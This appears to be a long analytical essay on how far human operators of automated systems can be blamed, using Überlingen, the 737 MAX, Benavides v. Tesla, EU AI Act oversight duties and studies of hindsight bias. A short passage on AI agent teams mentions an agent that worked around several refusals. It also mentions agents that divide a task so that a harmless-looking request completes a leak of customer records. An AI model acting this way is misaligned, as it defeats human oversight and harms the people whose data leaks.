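At 21:34:49, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend because of crossing traffic. The BFU found that by then he could no longer ensure the required separation. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

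A copilot in the Tupolev said TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them the other aircraft was at their two o'clock. Flight International reported that it was actually at about ten o'clock. The Tupolev continued to descend, and so did the Boeing, whose crew was following TCAS.

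Johnson's *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for another organisation, begins with a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of the controller and both crews. The table presents the main facts in a similar way.

| Who or what | What they knew or it held | What did not reach them or it |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich controller | The aircraft were on crossing paths, and he had told the Tupolev to descend | Karlsruhe's warning, the TCAS advisories, and the Boeing crew's report that they were descending |
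| Tupolev crew | The controller and TCAS had given them opposite instructions | A report that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend |
| Boeing crew | TCAS had told them to descend, and they were doing so | A report that the Tupolev was descending against its own advisory |
| TCAS computers | The altitudes of both aircraft and the advisories to both crews | The controller's instruction |
| Karlsruhe controllers | The aircraft were converging | Any answer from Zurich |

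#### The missing links

Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the Karlsruhe controllers had a duty to warn if they knew how the two crews could avoid each other. But they tried repeatedly to warn, so it would make no sense to blame them for staying silent. They could have broadcast on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first, and they could not reach him. BFU also could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

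The most important fact after 21:34:56 was that both aircraft were descending. The Tupolev's TCAS computer recorded the Boeing's advisory and its falling altitude. The computer had no active link to send advisories to controllers, so the Zurich controller depended on the crews to tell him. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory. BFU considered this delay too long in general, but thought the crew could not have reported sooner because the radio channel was busy. The controller did not hear the report. An audible alert had sounded in Zurich at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

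The Boeing's crew could listen to the controller's exchanges with the Tupolev, so his instruction for the Tupolev to descend was available to them. It is hard to blame them for not using it. The TCAS advisory came while the controller was still speaking, and one of the two pilots was away from his seat. They would also have had to realise that he was talking to the aircraft they were trying to avoid.

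#### Following different rules

TCAS coordinates two equipped aircraft by giving them opposite advisories, so their crews can avoid each other without speaking. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had accurately followed their first advisories. The crews together therefore had a plan that would have worked, and the group clause makes them blamable as a pair. Yet the Boeing's crew carried out their part correctly. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, they were the only people involved whom the report did not criticise.

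It is harder to decide whether the Tupolev's crew alone were blamable. Climbing would have prevented the collision if the Boeing descended, but the Tupolev's crew could not guarantee that it would. A strict reading of Naumov and Tao's definition would excuse them, because it requires a plan that works whatever the other crew does. That reading is too generous when everyone is supposed to follow a common rule. A driver who runs a red light cannot argue that stopping might not have prevented the collision if other drivers had also broken the rules.

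But the rule about TCAS was less clear than the rule about stopping at a red light. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described looking out for other aircraft and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important way to avoid collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but instructed pilots to follow TCAS advisories even against a controller's clearance. BFU concluded that the international and national rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had passed a TCAS course but had not practised using TCAS in a simulator and, according to their airline, had never faced a TCAS event in flight.

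The crew heard the advisory and mentioned it, so their mistake was choosing to follow the controller's instruction instead. A judge would have to decide whether a competent crew with their training would have known that TCAS took priority. The prohibition in their manual is evidence that they could have known. The conflicting passage, the repeated instruction and the 36 seconds between the advisory and the collision all count in their favour.

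Once TCAS had issued its advisories in that last minute, the controller could not have known that repeating his instruction was dangerous. The stronger case against him concerns the minutes before, when both aircraft were on his radar at the same altitude. Even then, much of the blame seems to belong to the managers who had left one person to do several jobs. FlightGlobal reports that Skyguide received the heaviest criticism and accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

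### Teams that include AI systems

TCAS follows fixed rules, so a crew that understands them can work out from its own advisory what another equipped aircraft's crew has been told. People who work with AI agents often cannot make such inferences. The practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* whose agent worked around several refusals could have asked it to read back the limit. A correct answer would have shown that the agent had received the limit, but it would have been weak evidence that the agent would follow it.

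Agents can also divide up knowledge so that the person supervising them doesn't see a danger. Suppose one agent copies customer records into a report, a second shortens the report, and a third asks permission to email it. As in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the last request may look harmless by itself. If the judge counts the agents as members of the team, their combined logs may contain enough information to make the team blameworthy for leaking the records. In practice the blame would then fall on the supervisor, because nobody can fine or dismiss the agents.

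To avoid this, the judge should ask what the software passed on to the supervisor, and who decided that it should pass on no more. The software should not simply show everything, because extra displays can distract, as they may have done in Skraaning and Jamieson's start-up experiment. A supervisor who receives every message between three agents may be no better informed, and may well be worse informed, than one who receives a single warning that the report contains customer records.

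## Legal duties to make a system's limits known to its operator

If an operator could not have known about one of the system's limits, a judge has to ask who should have informed them. This might be the manufacturer, which decided what the system displays, or the employer, which chose the people to train. Laws on AI systems, vehicles and weapons now assign parts of this duty in advance.

### The EU AI Act

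The EU AI Act divides the duty between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. Suppose the relief-valve plant is part of a power station, and the adviser that recommends what to do after each pressure release is one of its safety components. The adviser would probably count as a high-risk system, and three articles would apply:

- Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". They must cover the system's capabilities, the limits of its performance, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it may endanger people. If the adviser ignores the outlet temperature, the instructions should include that fact.
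- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

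The instructions in Article 13 are for the deployer, not the operator at the panel. If an employer received a complete and accurate account of the adviser's limits but never passed it on to the operator, the provider would have met Article 13, and the failure would be the employer's under Article 26. None of the three articles puts a duty on the operator personally.

Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to understand the system, but not that any particular overseer actually understand it, which is close to the standard of attainable awareness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) also reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just that one be present. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. If they are right, a provider that fails to make the system understandable also fails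 to create an overseer who can fairly be blamed for what the system does.

These articles do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

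Even then, a breach will not settle who pays the victims. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims involving AI easier to prove. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether a system's human fallback is real. That may be slightly too strong, because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts consider a product's instructions when deciding whether the product was defective.

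### Testing whether overseers can understand a system

It is much easier to check that instructions exist than to check that they enable anyone to understand the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with Article 14.

An auditor could assess human oversight with a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. This is inexpensive, but a company could tick every item while its overseers missed most of the system's errors. Alternatively, researchers could observe overseers monitoring the system for a set time and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes experts and money, and the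 results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear when to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, with an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also identify problems this would not solve. Nobody has defined how much understanding is sufficient, and some errors are hard to score because people disagree about the right answer, as they do about what is fair. Without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

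The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the causes of this bias do not match how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can put a reminder on the screen, but the deployer decides how many automated advisers the operator has to watch. Proving that bias affected a decision is also difficult when nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided. An operator who knows about the bias may still be affected by it.

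Companies may get little help with these duties from automated compliance checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that these tools cover the classification of systems better than the resulting duties, and that many stop where compliance begins to require substantial evidence. A certificate from such a tool would give a judge little evidence of what an operator could have understood.

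A judge deciding a single case has an easier job than a regulator, who needs to know whether overseers in general can understand the system. The judge only needs to know whether they could have understood the one limit that caused the harm, and a test with comparable operators, like the one described earlier for the valve, can answer that.

### Rules for automated vehicles and weapons

Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws in the EU, so the three articles do not apply to them directly. The rules for cars depend mainly on whether the person has to keep watching the road.

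| Rules | Who watches the road | What makers must do | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | The system, while active | Request a takeover, and normally wait at least ten seconds before starting an emergency stop if the driver does not respond | Must stay available to take over |
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | The driver | Monitor the driver's engagement, warn when it lapses, explain the system's limits and avoid misleading descriptions | Remains responsible throughout |
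| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle, while an authorised self-driving feature is active | Give a transition demand that the person can perceive, with enough time to prepare | Immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, until the transition period ends |
| US federal practice | The driver, with Level 2 systems | Correct safety defects, though no federal standard specifically governs what drivers must learn about a system's limits | Depends mainly on state law |

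Under the UK Act, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and does not have to monitor the road while the feature is active. The user's immunity ends when the time allowed by the transition demand runs out, so users become responsible for driving again only after they have had a chance to learn that they need to drive. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into believing that it can safely drive itself without monitoring. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

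*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) quotes American federal guidance that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system, which doesn't need constant monitoring, may appear the same to an average driver. Two cars could steer identically on the same motorway, yet one driver could legally stop monitoring the road while the other would be to blame for doing so. Drivers cannot tell whether they must monitor the road by watching how the car behaves, so the displays, the training and the product's name have to make it clear.

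American regulators mostly deal with poorly communicated limits after crashes, through investigations and recalls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and concluded that its controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA also found the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Tesla responded with a voluntary recall but did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the recall.

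The US Defense Department has a more direct rule for weapons. Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. It also calls for training that enables operators and commanders to understand the system's limits in realistic conditions. Realistic conditions matter because an operator may understand a limit in a classroom but fail to recognise it under fire. The directive is an internal policy, however, so it does not by itself give victims a right to sue.

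### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS could do it again five seconds later.

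The Lion Air pilots had no practical way to know that MCAS existed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed to let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the conditions in which MCAS could operate.

More than 80% of the 737 MAX fleet also lacked a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. The alert should have appeared when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Boeing had intended it to work on every 737 MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, put off the correction until a later software update, and did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

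Boeing justified leaving MCAS out by arguing that pilots did not need to know about it. They had already learned to switch off the electric motor that drives the tail surface if the surface moves on its own. In the terms used earlier, Boeing was claiming that pilots knew how to prevent the harm, because the same action would work whatever the cause.

There is some evidence for this. The day before the crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely without knowing about MCAS. But they had a third pilot to help. The captain of Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times without switching off the motor. The fault was also hard to recognise, because the procedure described continuous movement, whereas MCAS worked in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots corrected it. Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, found that the lack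 of guidance on MCAS in the manuals and training made it harder for the crew to respond properly.

The pilots of Flight 610 would not have learned about MCAS from the missing alert, so it might not have saved the flight once it was in the air. But the alert could have helped the day before, when a different crew flew the aircraft. KNKT noted that the earlier crew could not report an alert they never saw, and that such a report would have helped engineers find the miscalibrated sensor. Failing to inform one crew can therefore contribute to an accident involving another.

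By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA had ordered them to add instructions for switching off the motor. The crew did switch it off, but the aircraft was going so fast that they could not move the tail surface enough by hand. They apparently turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators argued that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to control the speed. This may be fair, but the crew's mistakes do not show that the new instructions were sufficient. Switching off the motor was the right first step, but following the instructions did not ensure that pilots could complete the remaining steps at that speed.

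### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had used the accelerator to raise the speed to 62 mph, although Autopilot would have limited it to 45 mph on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

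In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee, who was not a defendant, 67% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

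#### What McGee knew

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before the trial, summarised much of the evidence and shows why a single answer to "did the driver know?" would have been misleading.

| Fact | Did McGee know it? |
|---|---|
| He was responsible for watching the road | Yes, by his own testimony |
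| The car would not stop for stop signs | Yes, by his own testimony |
| The car might not brake for a parked vehicle | Apparently not, since he testified that he thought it would |
| Cruise control would not brake while he overrode its speed | A visual alert appeared about 66 seconds before the crash, but that does not show that he took it in |
| The junction and the Tahoe were ahead | No, because he was looking for his phone |

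McGee had never read the owner's manual, which warned that Autopilot's features might fail to brake for stationary vehicles. He described Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. The judge thought a reasonable juror could conclude that McGee saw himself as a captain, responsible for the journey but with a deputy able to step in. He could therefore have known that he was responsible without knowing what the car could not do.

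The best argument against McGee is that he knew the car would not stop at the stop sign, even if he trusted it to avoid other vehicles. He also admitted that, if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. He could have become aware of the danger without relying on the car's displays.

#### The case against Tesla

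Juries do not explain their verdicts, but this one accepted claims that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- geofencing, to stop drivers using Autopilot on roads like this one;
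- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Tesla knew that its precautions were not working on McGee. He had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He often pulled over after one, shifted the car into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the final drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. These warnings count against McGee, because he had every reason to know that he was not paying enough attention. But Tesla had recorded them all and still did not give him extra training or seriously restrict his use of Autopilot.

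The parties also disputed whether the warnings were adequate. The judge regarded the messages on the car's display as instructions rather than warnings, because they told drivers to pay attention without mentioning the risk of injury or death, which the manual did mention. In Florida, a driver who has not read a warning normally cannot blame the crash on its wording. The judge nevertheless left the claim to the jury, because a warning can also be inadequate if it is hard to find, and an expert for the plaintiffs had testified that the electronic manual was difficult to use.

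#### The recovered data

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. A car at 62 mph travels about 46 metres in that time, so a driver who was looking at the floor had no realistic chance to stop after the alert.

Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the "collision snapshot" from the crash, the data on what the car had detected. According to The Spokesman-Review, a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the car, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along. Electrek (2025) reports that Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' accident reconstruction expert, testified that Tesla had received the snapshot within minutes of the crash. The hacker also made a video from the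 data. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes the video as showing the system plotting a path straight through the Tahoe.

The data are strong evidence that Tesla's system had information it did not pass on to the driver, McGee. They are not evidence that McGee knew about the Tahoe. They also do not prove that a warning would have saved Benavides Leon, because that depends on when the car detected the danger and how quickly McGee would have responded.

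#### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that claims about Autopilot's safety had misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

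The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the danger of not watching the road was too obvious to need a warning, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash. It also fears that manufacturers will leave out useful safety features if adding one obliges them to add more. This point deserves weight because a car with no driver assistance would have exposed Tesla to less liability and might have been less safe for most drivers.

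The argument about obviousness is weaker. Everyone knows that looking away from the road is dangerous, but not everyone knows that a car that usually brakes for vehicles ahead may drive straight into a parked one. A court can also find a common practice unreasonable, as it did in *The T. J. Hooper*, where tugs lacked radios. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to suitable conditions and get better at detecting inattentive drivers. These measures had therefore been proposed before Tesla built McGee's car, even if other manufacturers had not adopted them.

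### Whether disclosure moves responsibility back to the operator

Manufacturers in these cases often rely on the following argument:

1. Operators have an excuse for not knowing about a limit only if they could not have known about it.
2. By disclosing the limit, the manufacturer makes it possible for operators to know about it.
3. After disclosure, responsibility for any harm that the limit causes therefore rests with the operator.

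Step 2 wrongly equates available information with attainable awareness. A warning remains available in the manual, but an operator facing a fault may have to remember it, recognise that it applies and respond within seconds. Tesla's manual contained at least 16 relevant warnings, several of them about various factors that might prevent the car from braking. A driver who had read them all would know that the car might fail to brake at some point, but not when it was about to do so.

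Some drivers on the Swedish test track crashed even though they had recently attended a class about the limit involved in their crashes. This does not excuse them all, but it makes it hard to claim that disclosure alone gives drivers what they need.

In the valve case, the manufacturer could reveal the lamp's limit in several ways, with very different results. This discussion assumes there is time for a quick look at the thermometer.

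| What the manufacturer provides | What a competent operator could know by 10:06 | Does responsibility move to the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence on page 212 of the manual: "Lamp shows command only" | At best, that the lamp proves nothing | Hardly |
| The same sentence, plus training to read the thermometer after every release | That the valve is leaking | Largely |
| A label beside the lamp: "Command sent. Check outlet temperature" | That the valve is leaking, if the operator knows what a high reading means | Largely |
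| A lamp that shows the valve's actual position | That the valve is open | Almost entirely |

Disclosing a system's limits shifts responsibility to the operator only if it gives them a way to prevent the harm, which sometimes means avoiding the situation. A driver who knows that a car may not brake for parked vehicles can refuse to use Autopilot on an unlit rural road, or pull over before picking up a phone. An operator who ignores such a warning may be to blame for that earlier choice, even if they could do nothing in the final seconds.

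Other messages can also weaken the effect of a disclosure. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, believed that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Months of uneventful driving can also make warnings seem less relevant.

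Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl for a new legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the automated system had given adequate alerts and information about the road and its own status. This is fairer than holding supervisors responsible for whatever they failed to notice, but it needs an exception for dangers they could have seen without the system's help. Otherwise, a driver could drop a phone, ignore a visible stop sign and escape liability because the car had not sounded an alarm.

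Step 3 also wrongly assumes that the manufacturer stops being responsible once the operator is responsible. A court dividing damages must make the shares add up to 100%, but moral responsibility does not have to be divided. Baum and colleagues allow two parties to be fully answerable for the same harm. McGee can therefore owe an explanation for looking away, and Tesla can owe one for letting him keep using Autopilot after 23 strikeouts.

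The Chamber objects that requiring more and more warnings will lead people to ignore them all. That is probably true, but it supports safer designs more than reliance on warnings. A manufacturer that sees from its own records that operators keep missing a warning can no longer reasonably expect it to protect anyone.

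## Avoiding errors in the final attribution of blame

When a judge decides how much to blame the operator in the relief-valve case, the judge already knows that the valve stuck open and that damage followed at 10:20. This knowledge makes the high thermometer reading seem like the most important information in the control room, but at 10:01 it was one number on a screen the operator had not opened.

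### "Loss of situation awareness" as a verdict

Accident reports often give "loss of situation awareness" as a cause. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that the phrase explains nothing, because it means only that we know more about the situation now than the people in it apparently did then. He repeats John Flach's warning about a circular explanation: operators lose awareness because they are complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost awareness.

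According to Dekker, 85% of the 1996 reports by Australia's transport accident investigator referred to a loss of situation awareness. He also describes a trial over an accident that killed two people, in which prosecutors treated an operator's loss of situation awareness as criminal negligence. He thinks that in such cases a description of what someone knew has turned into a duty to know it. Anyone can point afterwards to a fact that the operator missed, so a breach of this duty is easy to show.

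Dekker imagines a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The doctor agrees that accurate situation awareness is integral to good treatment, then admits not knowing that the same combination of drugs had harmed the patient 18 years earlier in another state. The lawyer ends the questioning there, without asking whether the doctor could have found this out.

Mica Endsley replied in the same issue of the journal. In the issue's editorial, *Situation awareness*, Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) report that she defended the concept as valid and useful for improving designs, and denied that using it implies blaming the operator. Her *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) argues that critics have misunderstood her model. Her other work supports her on blame. In *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, a set of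 slides from 2012, she notes that people typically attribute 60–80% of errors to the operator, but that poor system design induces most of these. The classification of aviation errors that she and Jones developed also has a separate category for information that was never available. But a prosecutor could still use the phrase as Dekker fears.

Salmon and colleagues share Dekker's objection to blaming individuals, but they keep the concept of situation awareness by applying it to whole systems. In their version of the cross-examination, the doctor answers that the information was somewhere in the system but never reached them. The lawyer then calls fourteen more witnesses, including the designer, the trainer and the chief executive. That would be a much better inquiry, but their general explanation is no more informative than the one it replaces. They say the system lost awareness because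 awareness is an "emergent property" of such systems, which would be equally true of any accident. A judge would still have to find out which of the fourteen should have passed on the information.

Dekker is right that "loss of situation awareness" is a poor explanation, but his objection does not apply to every claim about what an operator knew. The claim "At 10:06 the operator did not know that the relief valve was stuck" is circular if the damage is the only evidence for it, but not if a log shows that nobody opened the second screen and the operator is recorded telling a colleague that the valve had shut. That evidence establishes only that the operator did not know. To assign blame, the judge must still show that the operator could have known and had a duty to find out.

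### Hindsight and outcome bias

Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgment. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated the probability they would have given it. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, covering 95 studies, found an average hindsight bias of about 0.39 standard deviations, which is small to medium.

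Knowing the outcome can change a verdict. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought it should. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A third group also knew about the flood but was warned about hindsight, and 56% still found the city negligent.

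Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse after a bad result, even when everyone agrees on how likely that result was. It is separate from hindsight bias, which makes the harm seem more likely in retrospect. In experiments published by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey in 1988, people rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly if the patient survived than if the patient died, although the raters had all the information the doctor had. Those who were asked said that the outcome should not affect their rating.

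Suppose the relief valve sticks after 1% of releases, and after each of 100 releases an operator leaves the backup valve open without checking the thermometer. On average, one of those releases ends in damage. If skipping the check was careless, it was careless all 100 times, and a plant that disciplines the operator only after the damage punishes bad luck as well as carelessness.

Using the outcome is sometimes legitimate. A stuck valve is some evidence that valves of this type stick more often than the manufacturer thought, so an engineer should consider it when estimating the risk. But a judge should not assume that the operator could have made the same estimate before the valve stuck. The outcome also matters for compensation, which requires that damage occurred.

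Considering other explanations seems to work better than a warning. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists to judge a case after learning the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right showed less hindsight bias. In the valve case, a judge could similarly write down how a lit lamp and a high reading might fit a working valve, a faulty sensor and a leak. In a related method, Dekker (2002) has accident investigators reconstruct how people's actions and assessments made sense to them at the time.

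A stronger remedy is to hide the outcome from the people who evaluate the decision. The plant could give experienced operators the records from that night up to 10:06, mixed with records from nights when the relief valve shut normally, and ask what they would do next in each case. The records need to be mixed because reviewers who receive only one file will guess that something went wrong. Showing reviewers the displays as the operator had them, with the second screen unopened, would also help.

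### Blame in automated driving

Ordinary people's judgments about automated cars show another error, which is to recognise that someone could do little and blame them just as much. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people to read about a crash. The car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so. Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was:

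- paying full attention;
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds;
- thinking about dinner for a few seconds;
- reading news articles for a few minutes;
- daydreaming about a holiday.

On 100-point scales, participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to avoid the crash, and the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer. They rated the distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points lower than the attentive driver's, and the less aware they thought a driver was, the less able they thought the driver was to take control. But their ratings of ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They gave the car about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Distraction added about 10 points to the driver's responsibility, whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had let their mind wander.

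Beckers and colleagues assume that responsibility should decrease with ability. This assumption is too simple for the driver who was reading the news, because a judge can blame that driver for deciding to start reading. It is more convincing for the drivers whose minds wandered, since people do not usually decide to daydream, and most convincing for the driver who was paying attention throughout.

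The ratings may also measure more than blame. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Someone who gave the driver 90 points may have meant that it was the driver's job to take over, not that the driver deserved blame. A court that asked a jury a similarly broad question would have the same difficulty interpreting the answer.

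Other studies that Beckers and colleagues cite suggest that people are more likely to blame a driver who has controls. When a fully autonomous car has no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking over, people tend to hold the car or its manufacturer responsible. When a driver and an automated system share control and both make the same mistake, people blame the driver more than the system. However, a driver who had a steering wheel, and so some means of control, may not have had time to use it.

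Drivers like these are in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", the term Longo applied to people supervising drone swarms. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447.

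The term describes a risk, and a judge still has to check whether it fits the case. The Three Mile Island crew had poor training and faced a misleading lamp, so the term fits them fairly well. It fits George McGee, the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, less well, because he reached for his phone knowing the car would not stop for stop signs.

### Measuring the operator's causal contribution

The last person who could have acted did not necessarily determine what happened. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) separates role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, the person's contribution to the result. An employer may give someone a duty without the authority to carry it out, or the automation may in practice make the decision. Designers also often keep a person in the system for unexpected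 events that the person may be unable to handle.

Their measure of causal responsibility is the share of uncertainty about the system's action that remains once the automation's part is known. If Z is the action and Y is everything the automation detected, concluded and chose, then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. A score of 0 means the automation's part completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means it gives no information about the action.

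Suppose the plant's adviser recommends closing the backup valve half of the time, and the operator follows its advice, whatever it is, 90% of the time. Before hearing the advice, an onlooker has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the operator will do. After hearing it, the onlooker has

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The operator's score is therefore 0.47 / 1 = 0.47. The table compares four operators, assuming that the relief valve is stuck half the time and that the adviser is right 90% of the time whether or not it is stuck.

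| How the operator decides | Score | What the operator knows about the relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the adviser | 0 | Only what the adviser recommends |
| Follows the adviser, except one time in ten at random | 0.47 | Only what the adviser recommends |
| Reads a perfect thermometer and acts on it | 0.47 | Whether it is stuck |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | Nothing |

The operator who reads the thermometer disagrees with the adviser whenever the adviser is wrong, which is 10% of the time. The operator who departs from the advice at random does so equally often. Both get the same score, although the first always knows the state of the valve and the second has no information beyond the advice. The operator who tosses a coin gets the highest score. A judge therefore cannot use the measure to determine whether an operator meets the epistemic condition. It measures only how much difference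 the operator's choices, informed or not, made beyond what the automation had already determined.

The score is also an average over many occasions. Douer and Meyer intend it to help designers compare systems before anything goes wrong, and they assume the probabilities are known and stable. They contrast it with a measure applied after a single event, which gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to what other people did, that would have made the person's own action decisive. In the valve case, closing the backup valve would have prevented the damage without any other change, so N = 0 and the operator scores 1.

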